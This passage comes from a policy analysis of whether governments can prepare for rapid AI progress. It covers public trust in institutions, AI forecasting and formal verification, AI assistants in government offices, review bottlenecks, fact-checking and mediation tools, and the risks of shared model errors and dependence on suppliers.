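Across the OECD, 51% of people thought public institutions would be ready to protect lives in a large emergency, but only 42% thought their government would regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately. Only 5% of the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI.

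### Trust in the trustworthy

High trust is dangerous if the institution doesn't deserve it. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency told New Yorkers that their air was safe to breathe, which gave those who believed it less reason to protect themselves. The agency's inspector general later found that the agency had lacked the data to support that statement.

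A survey of trust therefore needs a companion measure of trustworthiness. Auditors could check how often an agency's public statements prove correct, how quickly it corrects its errors, and how many of its promises it keeps on time. The Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook, which includes the OECD's *Lobbying* (2026), assesses the rules and practices that 62 countries use to prevent corruption and finds that countries apply them unevenly.

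Public trust can be low even where measured integrity is high, as in Greece. The OECD ranks Greece's anti-corruption strategy and implementation among the strongest, yet trust in the Greek government fell from 32% in 2023 to 24% in 2025. The OECD suggests that the public may be slow to notice improvements. The assessment may also miss failings that Greeks can see, just as a country can score well on an AI readiness index for a well-written policy that nobody carries out.

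### Can policy raise trust within a few years?

Trust in government can rise quickly. In Japan it rose by 22 percentage points between 2021 and 2025, and South Korea and Britain regained all or nearly all of the trust they had lost by 2023. It is much harder to show that policy caused these increases. The governing party changed in both South Korea and Britain between the last two surveys, and the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) finds that trust is most strongly associated with partisanship and with whether people feel they have a say in politics.

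The OECD analysed countries where trust had changed by at least four points since 2023. In all but two, changes in how people viewed the government's conduct accounted for at least 40% of the shift. Views of how the government handled complex decisions mattered far more than views of everyday services. But people who like a new prime minister may give better answers to every question about the government, so this doesn't prove that better decisions raise trust. Better services alone seem to do little to raise it. Satisfaction with administrative services rose from 64% in 2021 to 67% in 2025, while trust in government ended almost where it started, at about 43% in the countries with data for all three surveys.

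Trust can take much longer to recover after a deep loss. In a different survey, Greek trust in government fell from over 50% in 2004 to 7% in 2012, during the country's economic crisis, and had not risen above 37% by 2023. A government preparing for rapid AI progress can't count on regaining that much trust in time.

A government can work through institutions that people already trust, as Liberia's did during its Ebola epidemic. On average, 63% of people in OECD countries trust the police and 46% trust their local government. In France, trust in local government is 30 points higher than trust in the national government, so an urgent request to install a software update might work better there if it came from town halls.

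## Which traits could AI tools strengthen in advance?

AI tools can arrive much faster than lost trust can recover, and some could strengthen institutions before a fast shock. But a tool can help the person using it without helping the institution. An official who drafts letters in half the time helps the ministry only if citizens get sooner or better answers.

### Forecasting

Accurate forecasts would give officials more time to prepare. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten.

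| Contest | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Most bots are much weaker than the top ten. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, about as far behind as the best bots were in 2024. A government would therefore need some skill to choose a good forecasting service. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

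Other comparisons also indicate that AI has nearly caught up with top human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses different questions, though its human forecasts date from 2024. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup in August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems finished the cup in first and second place, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

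There is much less evidence that institutions make better decisions with these forecasts. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published predictions from three AI systems next to those of experts, but nobody has to act on either. NIST was slow to respond even to a backlog it could already see, so a better forecast might not have helped it much.

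Contest questions also have clear answers within months. Metaculus scored its spring 2026 bots on 297 questions about events up to May. Officials facing a new kind of shock have to think of the right question first, and they have few past cases for checking whether events forecast at 5% happen about 5% of the time. One useful indicator is the share of major decisions for which officials wrote down a probability beforehand. Auditors could later check how accurate those probabilities were.

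### Proofs that software won't crash

Programmers usually test software by running it on many inputs and watching for failures, but they can't try every input. A ten-byte file can take about 10²⁴ forms, and a computer that tested a million of them a second would need 38 billion years to try them all.

Formal verification replaces those tests with a mathematical proof. Engineers describe the program and the chip it runs on in a precise language, then state a property, such as "no input makes this program read memory it shouldn't". Somebody writes a proof that the property holds, and a separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. This makes the work suitable for AI.

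Formal proofs about software used to be rare because they took so much expert labour. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. Some libraries had bugs that Claude had to find and fix before it could complete the proofs.

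The proofs cover only 239 entry points that testers already used, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of chip running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point is sound, because a proof that a benefits system follows its formula is of little use to claimants if the formula misstates the law.

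A hospital that uses one of the verified libraries becomes less vulnerable without training anyone. But a government's technical capacity grows only if its officials can judge whether the property that was proven is the one they need.

AI tools that only find flaws can add to an institution's workload. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. Some reports were recent, and developers may have made fixes Anthropic didn't know about. But the company also describes open-source maintainers as a major bottleneck, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Proofs could spare these maintainers and NIST some work, because a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once.

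### AI assistants in government offices

In late 2024, the British government gave 20,000 officials Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for documents, email and meetings. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, but the trial had no comparison group.

Britain's Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial over the same months, with 1,000 licences, and observed some staff doing set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time staff saved had made it more productive.

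AI models have improved enormously since 2024, so the spreadsheet result is probably obsolete. It is less clear that better models would improve public services, because a department has to use the time it saves for something the public would notice.

An AI tool is more likely to help an institution if it takes over a step that everyone else is waiting for. The British government built Consult, which sorts public comments on proposed policies into themes. Officials tested it in 2025 on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and it found nearly the same themes as human analysts. Using it could bring a decision forward by weeks if ministers are ready to make it.

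### Why faster tasks may not mean faster decisions

Software development provides the best evidence on what happens after a task speeds up, because every stage leaves a record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when AI tools were less common. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

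| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review ("pull requests") | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. The number of new apps in the major app stores also grew, but people's total use of new apps did not.

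Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines work from the stage before with human effort, and one is a poor substitute for the other. Their estimated elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is only 0.25. If both inputs start at 1 and, to keep the example simple, have equal weight, a stage produces

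*Y* = (½*X*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3),

where *X* is the work that arrives and *H* is human effort. Doubling *X* raises output by 21%. Multiplying *X* by ten raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited supply would add almost nothing more.

Evidence from companies also supports this. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked 718 firms and found that AI agents increased lines of code by 30%. They found no significant rise in completed work and could rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision.

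One company did better. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the firm did not later reverse a larger share of them. This suggests that a determined organisation can get more code through review, although more pull requests may not mean more finished products.

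In government, the later stages are legal review, negotiation between agencies, and consent. Suppose a ministry takes 100 days to issue a rule and spends 20 of them drafting it. Drafting ten times as fast would cut those 20 days to two, shortening the whole process by 18%. Even instant drafting would shorten it by only 20%. The table compares faster drafting with other reforms, also using invented figures.

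| | Drafting | Legal review | Consent of other agencies | Publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 | **100** |
| Drafting ten times as fast | 2 | 30 | 40 | 10 | **82** |
| Legal review also twice as fast | 2 | 15 | 40 | 10 | **67** |
| No AI, but agencies agree most terms in advance | 20 | 30 | 5 | 10 | **65** |

In this example, a prior agreement between agencies saves slightly more time than both AI tools together. Faster drafting can also slow a ministry down. If its lawyers can review ten drafts a week and AI raises the number they receive from nine a week to twelve, 52 drafts will be waiting after six months, and each new one will wait more than five weeks for review.

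Demirer advises managers to "look at where people are spending too much of their time", according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A government that has timed each step of its decisions can follow that advice. AI may well speed up legal review by finding conflicts with existing law. But a legislature's consent has value because elected representatives give it, so a government can't delegate that step to a machine.

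### Fact-checking and community notes

AI can check far more claims than human fact-checkers can, but an early experiment showed how this might backfire. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed Americans ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 political headlines. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but was usually unsure about the true ones. On average, participants became no better at telling true headlines from false, and they believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false. Today's models make fewer such mistakes.

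Community notes add a human check on the social network X, where volunteers propose notes that correct or explain a post and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if people who have usually disagreed with one another find it helpful. In July 2025, X began letting AI systems write notes too, while leaving the rating to people.

AI can also merge several proposed notes into one. In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested this on 100 posts. People asked to choose between the AI's note and the best existing one preferred the AI's 75% of the time. This is good evidence that AI can write notes people like, but weaker evidence that it makes a platform's users better informed.

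Volunteers' attention is probably the bottleneck. If AI writes ten times as many notes and the number of ratings stays the same, each note gets a tenth as many ratings on average, and good notes may appear later or never. The share of a false post's views that occur after an accurate note appears is a better measure than the number of notes.

### Can an AI mediator help people agree?

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works as follows:

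1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the rankings to select the most widely acceptable ones.
4. The members rank these statements themselves and criticise the winner. The system then revises it, and the members vote again.

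More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards. But the human mediators were not professionals, and participants knew that their agreements would not lead to any law.

Public authorities have since used simpler tools on real decisions. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for its future and cast more than a million votes on one another's ideas. AI summarised where they agreed. Local leaders got a much broader picture of opinion than a public meeting provides, but residents chose whether to take part, so those who did may not have been typical. The project also had no comparison group.

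Taiwan had tied such a process more closely to legislation. In March 2024, its digital ministry brought together about 450 citizens in small online groups with an automated moderator to discuss fraudulent advertising. The citizens backed stronger duties for online platforms, and that summer parliament passed an anti-fraud law that included them. The case suggests that a government can consult a cross-section of the public within weeks, though the law might have passed without the consultation.

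AI mediation suits disputes in which people have more in common than they realise. It would be less useful to AI developers racing each other, who would still need inspections. No good evidence yet shows that AI mediation raises trust in government.

### The case for adopting AI early

Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, argues that the American government should adopt AI steadily now, for three reasons. AI-driven dangers may arrive too quickly for an ordinary bureaucracy to understand. Companies and other groups that use AI well could gain power over democratic institutions that don't. And a government that waits will probably rush to adopt AI after a crisis, with less time to test systems and fewer suppliers to choose from.

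Preparation takes time because agencies must first train their staff and organise their data, much of which sits in incompatible systems or on paper. Buying the tools can also be slow.

Agencies also need time to establish that a tool is reliable. If a tool makes no mistakes in *n* typical cases, an agency can be 95% sure only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, it would need about 300 cases without a mistake to show an error rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to show one below 0.1%. An office that handles 20 cases a week would need 15 weeks to reach 300 cases and nearly three years to reach 3,000. It could shorten the wait by testing the tool on old cases, but a fast shock may produce cases unlike the old ones, and a new version of the model needs at least some new tests.

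One objection to Vaintrob is that governments lack the will to regulate AI more than they lack the ability. Better tools won't help ministers restrain AI companies if the ministers don't want to. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects adopting AI tools to produce good policy by itself. But an election or an accident can change a government's will within weeks, while its abilities take years to build, so it makes sense to start with those.

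A stronger objection is that adopting AI could weaken a government's will to regulate it. A government that runs its tax office on one company's model has a reason not to suspend that model. Vaintrob lists this danger and suggests separating officials who buy AI from those who regulate it. She also accepts that government purchases could encourage investment in AI and hasten the development of dangerous systems. Governments sometimes use their powers badly, and AI would make those powers more effective.

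Vaintrob's claim that gradual adoption is safer than a rush is plausible, but she supports it more with reasoning than evidence. It is most convincing for uses where mistakes are visible and reversible, such as sorting comments or looking for flaws in the government's own software. American agencies have already increased their use of AI quickly without always documenting how they manage its risks, so they may now need better testing more than encouragement to adopt it. Vaintrob also recommends preparing for failure by having teams of experts ready to help a government that adopts AI in a hurry, and outside evaluators who could take over some tasks if the government can't do them.

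### What could go wrong

Agencies that use the same model may make the same mistakes. Suppose three agencies independently watch for attacks and each misses 10% of them. Only 0.1% of attacks would get past all three. If they all rely on one model that misses 10%, nearly 10% could get past all three, although each agency's own record would look no worse than before.

Buying AI tools from several companies only partly protects agencies from shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Agencies should measure how often their tools fail on the same cases, and keep some human checks that don't start from the AI's answer.

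Dependence on a supplier is easier to see beforehand. A company can raise its prices, withdraw a model or suffer a breach. A foreign government can also interfere, as the White House did when it temporarily stopped British officials from testing advanced American models. An agency could count the essential services that would stop if one supplier's model became unavailable, then measure how long it takes to switch to another.

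Staff may also lose skills they no longer practise. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of examinations before the clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The comparison wasn't randomised, so differences between patients or workloads may explain part of the drop. Still, it is a good reason for government offices to hold some drills with the AI switched off and compare the results from year to year.

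AI could also strengthen officials without strengthening those who check them. If a benefits agency uses AI to make three times as many decisions and the same share of claimants appeal, the tribunal will receive three times as many cases. Without more judges or better tools, people will wait longer to have the agency's mistakes corrected. Vaintrob imagines secure systems that find signs of waste or corruption and report them to legislators. Such tools are unlikely to appear by themselves, because the agencies with the largest technology budgets have little reason to buy them. Outsiders can check for this imbalance by comparing what a government spends on AI for its agencies with what it provides to auditors, courts and the legislature.
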